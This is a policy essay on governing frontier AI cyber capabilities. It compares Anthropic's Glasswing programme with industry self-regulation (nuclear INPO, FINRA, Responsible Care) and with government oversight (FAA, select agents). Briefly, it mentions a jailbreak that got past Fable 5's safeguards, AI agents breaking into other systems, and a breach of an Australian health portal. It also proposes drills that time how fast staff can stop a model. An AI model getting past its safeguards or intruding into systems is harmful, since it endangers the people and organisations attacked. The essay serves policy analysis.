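Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours large suppliers over individual hospitals, which is sensible if the suppliers pass their fixes on to customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check how it applied the criterion. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were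 reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic kept access restricted because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. It therefore looked for ways to share the benefits without handing over the model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a related model with safeguards that block much security work. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, would run inside other companies' security products. A customer would get a suggested patch, for example, but could not ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

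On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that fits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. An application process is fairer than an invitation, and many more defenders can use it, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

The arrangement also depends on one company's standing with one government. When the Commerce Department's June order led to the 18-day shutdown of Mythos 5, a defender that relied on the model would have had to use something else, whatever Anthropic wanted.

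Glasswing also does not bind anyone else, as Fathom complained. In June Anthropic said it expected many companies to build similar models within six to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI has chosen to run a comparable programme, Daybreak, which suggests that other developers can be persuaded by a good example. But if even one developer released a similar model without safeguards, attackers would have the capabilities that Glasswing was meant to keep from them.

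### What became of the independent body

Anthropic has not handed Glasswing over to an independent body. In October it moved Glasswing's members into its own verification programme instead. Two newer organisations do parts of the job Anthropic had in mind for such a body, but neither decides who may use a powerful model.

The closer match is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It aims to give maintainers one reliable contact instead of many separate reports. A shared team of security staff checks and coordinates repairs under a single disclosure process. If an important piece of software has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort. The founders promised engineers and money, which Glasswing lacked most. Poireault (2026) reported that Akrites would start accepting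 flaw reports in September.

The other is Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse that Trump's June order called for. It opened in July and uses a reporting platform that the government runs with the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anyone can report a flaw. Officials hope to spread the search for flaws across more software, so that experts don't duplicate each other's work. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and at its launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts thought the government had promised too much, though the scheme might help organisations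 decide what to patch first.

Glasswing began more than three months before Gold Eagle opened, which is a point in favour of letting a company lead. Finding flaws is close to a best-shot problem, so one well-funded company can do a lot of it for everyone. But repairs need thousands of maintainers and users to act, and Anthropic itself has turned to shared bodies for help with them. There is now some risk of having too many shared bodies. Cybersecurity Dive also lists a third coordination scheme, Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, which is a founding member of Akrites.

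### The August letter

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls for a collective response and says that "no single company should control the future".

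The letter has requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an urgent job for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. Where it cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in some other way.
- Security companies should help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools, and check that the repairs work.
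- Governments should pay for defence where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities cannot afford it, and speed up programmes that give trusted defenders access to advanced models.
- Frontier AI companies should provide access, training and "significant funding", and share tools and threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

The letter also proposes measuring success by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether repairs work, rather than by the number of flaws found. If Anthropic published such figures for Glasswing, people could judge what the project has done for a water utility as well as for the maintainers of curl.

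TechInformed points out that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or amounts of money. A frontier company could therefore sign it and give defenders nothing without breaking a promise.

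## How well industries have policed themselves in nuclear power, finance and chemicals

Each company that signed the August letter can decide how much to do about it. Some older industries went further and paid for a body to inspect, rate or punish their members. American nuclear operators did this with considerable success. The stockbrokers' own regulator for years ignored a pricing practice that cost investors money. A large study of chemical makers found no sign that their programme made members cut pollution faster than other companies. Members paid in all three cases, so the source of the money cannot alone explain why the results differed.

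### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. Nobody passed an effective warning about the problem to Three Mile Island.

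The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, made other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer close for modifications, and it stopped licensing new reactors for most of a year. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that operators came to see their fates as linked, because the public and the NRC would judge all of them by the worst-run plant, and another accident there might end the industry. A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to care how other companies trained their staff.

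Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 and have paid for it ever since. According to Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, they wanted to learn from the US Navy, which had run reactors for decades with an extraordinary safety record. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear fleet.

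INPO's main tool is peer review. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance jobs and question people at every level. The team reports its findings to the chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At the next review, the team checks whether the company has fixed the problems. INPO also studies incidents at all plants and tells the other plants what to change, the step that was missing before Three Mile Island. Blandford and May think INPO is so effective partly because it deals with workers, managers and top executives separately.

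Once a year, the chief executives met in private and INPO's president showed them every company's ratings by name. Few executives wanted their peers to see them with the worst score. Outsiders could not see the ratings, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a public-interest group had requested. Confidentiality probably made plant staff more candid, but people living near a badly rated plant could not find out that it was badly rated.

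A low rating costs money too. The operators' mutual insurer, founded in 1980, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Operators probably created INPO more out of fear of the NRC and the public than because of the federal liability law Devanney credits, which makes every operator contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its insurance covers. In 1979 that contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would cost.

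INPO cannot close a plant, and for years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives soon left. Executives who ignored INPO knew it could show its assessment of their plant to the NRC. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has done so twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

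### Did the plants get safer?

In 1980 American reactors generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. The figure rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Over the same 20 years, workers' combined radiation dose at an average reactor fell by about 85%. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

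INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules and its enforcement at the same time. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge particular plants, and to the regulation that followed the accident. Rees, who interviewed well over a hundred people, gives INPO a much larger role. Both accounts can be right, since operators who feared the NRC and the protesters had more reason to listen to INPO.

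Peer review also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC had caught the problem, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

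### A regulator paid for by brokers

Congress passed a law in 1938 that let stockbrokers regulate trading outside the exchanges, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was formed the next year. The idea was that brokers understood the business, could respond quickly and would save the government from building a large bureaucracy. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its members to form FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body.

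FINRA charges its members fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of staff they register. It keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which reduces the temptation to fine brokers for the income. It can also suspend brokers or bar them from the industry. The SEC approves its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA.

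*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for AI. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits President Franklin Roosevelt with rejecting a takeover of the banks in favour of supervised self-regulation, and contrasts America's thriving capital markets with Europe's. That comparison proves little, because the two economies differ in many other ways. Gruver also predicts that nobody would use an AI product from outside such a body, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so investors' caution doesn't explain its membership.

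### What the dealers got away with

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market made money by buying shares at one price and selling them at a slightly higher one. They could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they used only even eighths, so the gap between the two prices was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the dealer, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth of a dollar.

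The SEC (1996) found that dealers treated this convention as a professional norm and sometimes enforced it by intimidation. Dealers who offered customers a better price could face harassment or refusals to trade. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, but the pressure to conform made one largely unnecessary. Dealers also shared information that could move prices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*, one firm told its rivals that it was about to stop recommending a stock and sell large numbers of shares.

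The NASD knew about the pricing convention by 1990 and did not investigate it properly. Committees made up mainly of NASD members ran almost all its disciplinary cases, and dealers also influenced its rules and decisions about whom to admit. The NASD also owned Nasdaq, so a scandal would have hurt its business. This is a clear case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

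Government supervision did not prevent it. In 1963 an SEC study had already described dealers who shared customers' information, failed to honour their quoted prices and blackballed competitors. The unusual gap in the prices became public in 1994 because two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed it in trading data. The SEC later accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

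In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD. The NASD committed to spending $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement instead of paying a fine. It separated the regulation of brokers from the running of Nasdaq, hired professional hearing officers and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. In 1997 about three dozen dealers agreed to pay investors roughly $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

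### FINRA asks for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse one of those reforms, the public majority on its board. FINRA has described its current board as having 12 public members, ten industry members and its chief executive. Under the proposal, industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board would have seven industry members and five public ones, and the largest would have ten and nine. Industry members could also hold a majority on the nominating and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

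FINRA's best argument is that it no longer has the conflict of interest that did so much damage in the 1990s, because the NASD finished selling Nasdaq in 2006. Professional staff now decide whom to charge, members do not judge the cases, and the SEC still supervises everything. FINRA also wants to use more of the industry's expertise, but it could consult experts without giving their employers a board majority. A board that controls nominations and policy can also influence the staff without deciding cases.

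Others had complained about FINRA's governance long before this. *FINRA Governance Review*, which Stoltmann and Edwards wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, argued that the industry already had substantial control even with a public majority on the board. *Reforming FINRA*, which Burton (2017) wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that FINRA has a regulator's power without the transparency and fair procedures expected of a government agency. An AI body could face both complaints. Whatever the SEC decides, a rule about who sits on the board may last only until members persuade the government that the scandal that prompted it happened too long ago to matter.

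### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit-rating agencies illustrate the risk of letting a company pay for the rating of its own product, although they do not police an industry. Until about 1970, investors paid for bond ratings. The agencies then started charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

By the 2000s, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were earning large fees by rating securities built from thousands of home loans. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one that offered the highest rating. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. Banks and pension funds around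 the world had bought such securities because they looked almost as safe as government debt.

The ratings failed partly because issuers paid for them, and partly because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The agencies had decades of data on corporate bonds and thousands of corporate customers, so losing one hardly mattered. They had little experience with the new mortgage securities, and a small number of banks brought in much of that business. An AI evaluator has even fewer possible customers and newer tests, so its position is more like that of an agency rating mortgage securities.

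In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would choose the rating agency for each complex security, so that banks could no longer shop around for a favorable rating. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system. Anthropic has suggested that an agency could assign AI evaluators at random, which would deal with the same problem. The financial industry's experience is a reason to put random assignment in the original law instead of leaving it for later.

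Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also draws on this history in the Roosevelt Institute essay *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026). He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations in AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The Nasdaq case supports his argument but also shows that formal public oversight is not enough, since it existed for decades while the dealers overcharged investors.

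### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

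The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in the United States in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, including emergency planning, safety at work and preventing pollution. But companies set their own targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but the code set no minimum reduction. King and Lenox note that a scheme to save office paper could have counted.

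Companies also assessed their own progress in a yearly report, which the chief executive signed and nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was cautious partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

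King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked without such penalties. They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A simple total of the pounds released would have been misleading, because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore multiplied the amount of each chemical by a toxicity weight and added up the results:

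weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released × toxicity weight).

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the government's threshold for reporting a spill. Companies had to report a spill of one pound of arsenic, but a spill of isopropyl alcohol only if it reached 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry that year. If the estimate was 100, a facility that emitted 130 was dirtier than its peers and one that emitted 70 was cleaner. This let them compare large plants with small ones and follow each company's improvement over time.

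King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier facilities than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Large and well-known companies were too, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster than non-members, and some of their tests suggested that members improved more slowly.

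Two problems could explain this. Poor performers may join to benefit from the reputation of good ones (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once the programme shields them from criticism (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds a third problem, free riding, since companies that do nothing still gain if others improve the industry's image.

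The study measured only toxic releases, so it could not show whether members had become better at preventing accidents or handling emergencies. If members taught their suppliers and customers to pollute less, non-members would have improved too, which would have hidden some of the programme's benefit. Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that the programme cut their accidents by about two-thirds. Members had more reason to take the advice on accidents seriously, because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

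By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a standard management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited the research with helping to improve the programme. But the association had abolished another check, its public advisory panel, in 2000. In the web essay *Environmental Ethics*, a former member of that panel calls self-regulation a partial success that cannot replace government rules.

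### What made the difference

In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) had already traced weaknesses in Responsible Care to the difficulty of collective action. King later concluded that successful programmes rely on outside pressure, such as a threat of regulation, and on impartial checks on members' compliance. The history of the three industries suggests four conditions that make it easier for members to restrain each other.

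| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Nasdaq dealers before 1996 | Chemical makers in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong, because one accident could close everyone's plants | Weak, because the dealers all profited from the abuse | Partial, because the public blamed the whole industry but could not tell who was careless |
| A state able to punish | The NRC could shut a plant | The SEC could penalise the NASD but acted late | Pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes |
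| Comparable measurements | Shutdowns, radiation doses and peer ratings | Public prices, which the NASD failed to follow up | Public data on emissions, but members graded themselves on the codes |
| Few members | About 55 companies | Thousands of firms | About 180 companies |

Having few members is probably the least important of these. Three rating agencies dominated their market and still failed, while FINRA can discipline thousands of brokers because the law requires them to join. In a small group, it is easier to notice who is not contributing, and a leading company may be willing to pay more than its share, but it is also easier for members to collude.

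Frontier AI meets this condition fairly well in the United States, where the heads of the six companies in the White House accord could sit around one table. Chinese developers are outside that group, but this need not rule out peer review. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators founded a worldwide association that included Soviet plants. Its members began exchange visits during the Cold War and peer reviews a few years later.

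AI companies are less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear operators were. The attack on Hugging Face led to bills in Congress that would bind every frontier developer, so the other companies did face some of the political consequences. But the class action over the attack is against OpenAI, and the Commerce Department's order in June affected only Anthropic's models. The NRC had closed reactors similar to the one at Three Mile Island, but regulators did not tell other AI companies to stop using similar training methods. The mutual insurer that Trout and colleagues propose would give the companies a larger stake in how careful the others are.

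The United States also has no AI regulator like the NRC. The Frontier Model Forum lacks a legal mandate, compulsory membership and government oversight, as Lawfare points out. A company that left the forum after a bad review would lose little. The European Commission can now fine developers and restrict their models in Europe, which might make a similar forum more effective there. If Congress passed one of the bills that would let a federal agency block dangerous models, an American industry body could threaten its members with regulatory action, as INPO did.

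Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. A reactor's emergency shutdown is hard to hide because the plant stops supplying electricity and the operator must report it by law, but an AI agent can break into another company's system without anyone noticing for weeks. A simple count of incidents would also make the companies that search hardest look worse. OpenAI's list of published cases, for example, may be long partly because it looked for them. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months.

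A body could still measure companies' performance by planting the same fault in every company's systems and timing how long staff take to detect it and stop the model. It could also record how many days a company takes to warn the victim of a real incident. After OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal, the warning took about three months. Unannounced exercises would be harder to game than a yearly self-assessment, and chief executives could compare the results as INPO's members compared their ratings.

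### Competing for customers

The strongest reason to doubt that AI companies could copy INPO is that nuclear operators did not compete for customers when they founded it. Most were local monopolies, and state regulators set their electricity prices to cover approved costs, which usually included safety work. One company could tell another how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers to it. An AI company that explains how it keeps a new model under control may also reveal how it trained that model, and if it delays the model for more tests, its customers can go elsewhere.

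From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold or transferred nearly half of the country's reactors to companies that relied on market revenue. INPO survived, and the reactors kept running more reliably than they had in the 1980s. Hatz argues that differences between nuclear power and AI can be as instructive as similarities, and here the useful difference is what the companies compete over.

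A reactor owner earns more by avoiding breakdowns. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day of unplanned shutdown. Better maintenance may therefore pay for itself, and taking more risks doesn't make the electricity more attractive to customers. An AI company, however, can win customers by releasing a more capable model a month early, even if the extra month would have made the model safer.

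Some AI security work resembles maintenance, such as guarding model weights or stopping an agent from damaging the company's own computers. The record on chemical accidents suggests that members of an industry body might make real progress on both. Those companies have much less to gain from delaying a profitable model that could help someone attack a hospital, and the case of the Nasdaq dealers shows that an industry can treat a practice as normal for years when it harms other people. Rules about when to release a model would therefore need a public authority that could punish the first company to break them.

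## How well government regulators have kept up with aircraft, pathogens and AI

An authority that punishes companies for releasing dangerous models has to be able to tell which models are dangerous, but the people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it. Aviation regulators have had this problem for decades, and governments have also faced it in research on dangerous pathogens. It arose with AI in June 2026, when the US government held back the newest models of two companies within two weeks of each other.

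### How an aircraft gets its certificate

American airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree which rules apply. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a way to show that the design complies, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight, and then carries it out. Someone checks the results and signs off on them.

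The person who checks an aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often works for the manufacturer. Under a scheme the FAA created in 2005, a company such as Boeing can run a unit of its own employees to make these checks. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

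Regulators delegate to draw on company expertise as well as to save money. An engineer who works on flight controls every day knows them better than an official who sees a new design every few years. If company staff handle the routine checks, officials can concentrate on whatever is new or risky. But officials depend largely on the manufacturer to tell them which parts those are.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

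Boeing certified the MAX as a version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed the way it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software to move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. MCAS could now act repeatedly on a false reading from one sensor, although the plane had two. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements did not. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

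On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

An international panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had scattered information about MCAS across documents and groups, so the FAA could not judge the system as a whole. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt such pressure. The committee's final report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5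 billion to resolve a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

The FAA failed only partly because of ignorance. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the plane within a day or so of the second crash, but the FAA waited until 13 March, when most other countries had already acted.

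A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA now approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a new and critical design feature before it can delegate the checks. The agency grounded the MAX for 20 months and took over from Boeing the final sign-off on each new plane.

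Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, but federal investigators faulted the FAA as well as Boeing for failing to correct repeated lapses in the factory's procedures.

An AI authority would also have to leave much of the testing to companies' own staff, so requiring companies to report later changes would matter as much as the first test. Developers change their models and the tools connected to them far more often than Boeing changes a plane.

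### Why flying became safer anyway

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, navigation and collision warnings account for much of the improvement, and airlines have a strong reason to buy them because their customers are on board. Two institutions outside the FAA also helped.

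Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the regulator freely. The board works out why a plane crashed, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Litigants cannot use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes companies more willing to help. METR and Redwood Research did similar work after the attack on Hugging Face, but they depended on OpenAI for access, whereas an airline has no say in whether the board investigates it.

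Aviation also has a confidential reporting system, which grew out of an accident in December 1974. A TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

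Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. Pilots had not trusted the FAA to run the system, because it could suspend their licences. NASA has received more than two million reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. An AI version could let engineers describe a near miss without exposing themselves or their employer to punishment, though a company would still have a duty to promptly warn anyone its model had harmed.

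Collecting reports is useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then found records of more than 15,000 times since October 2021 that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, data the FAA could have studied before the crash.

### Where scientists' restraint was enough

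In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but most followed them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

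Restraint was fairly easy in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on the same few funders, and nobody had a product to rush to market. Partly by luck, the danger also turned out to be smaller than many had feared. AI companies have investors and customers to satisfy, so they would lose much more from a pause than Berg's colleagues did.

### Where governments added law

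In 1995 an Ohio man with white supremacist links ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud in how he ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. A 2002 law then required laboratories to register before keeping select agents. The FBI vets the people who handle them, and federal inspectors visit the laboratories.

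Regulators have enforced these rules. In 2006 Texas A&M University failed to report that a laboratory worker had been infected with a select agent. A watchdog group uncovered the case the next year through a public records request. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. In 2019 the CDC halted select agent research at the army's main biodefence laboratory over problems with its waste water treatment. An AI regulator with similar powers could have penalised OpenAI for warning Australia so late about the breach of the country's health portal.

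Registration cannot stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax attacker was a scientist at the same army laboratory, who had authorised access, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. A list of dangerous organisms also does little to control experiments that make an organism more dangerous.

That gap became obvious in 2011, after research teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin each produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. NIH had paid for both projects. In December a federal advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods. It had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it. Leading flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing them in full, one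 unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer.

The Dutch government had meanwhile required the Rotterdam team to obtain an export licence before sending its paper abroad, and it granted the licence. But by the time officials considered the danger, the viruses already existed and many scientists knew roughly how the teams had made them.

The US government has repeatedly revised its policy on risky research since then. It introduced reviews of certain experiments in 2012, stopped funding some of them in 2014, resumed funding under a new review process in 2017 and published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, a day before that policy was due to start, President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous experiments and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they missed the deadline. These policies work mainly through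 federal grants, so they have little effect on a private laboratory that is not working with select agents.

DNA suppliers have the same difficulty. Since 2009, many of the largest companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily checked both the customer and the requested sequence. But checking costs money, and a customer with bad intentions can look for a supplier that skips it, so security depends on the least careful supplier. In a test with FBI approval, MIT researchers placed orders that should have raised questions, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A federal rule that would have required government-funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen was also due in spring 2025. Trump's order sent it back to be revised within 90 days, and officials missed that deadline too.

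Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the synthetic DNA market than gene research in 1974. In both markets, several companies compete, screening annoys honest customers, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

### How Washington switched off two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected security teams Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted about a day later, according to Rasser. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model anywhere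 in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, though the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

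It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, may count as an export, but the rules exempt the version a computer runs, even though an expert could partly reconstruct the source from it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees neither its code nor its weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

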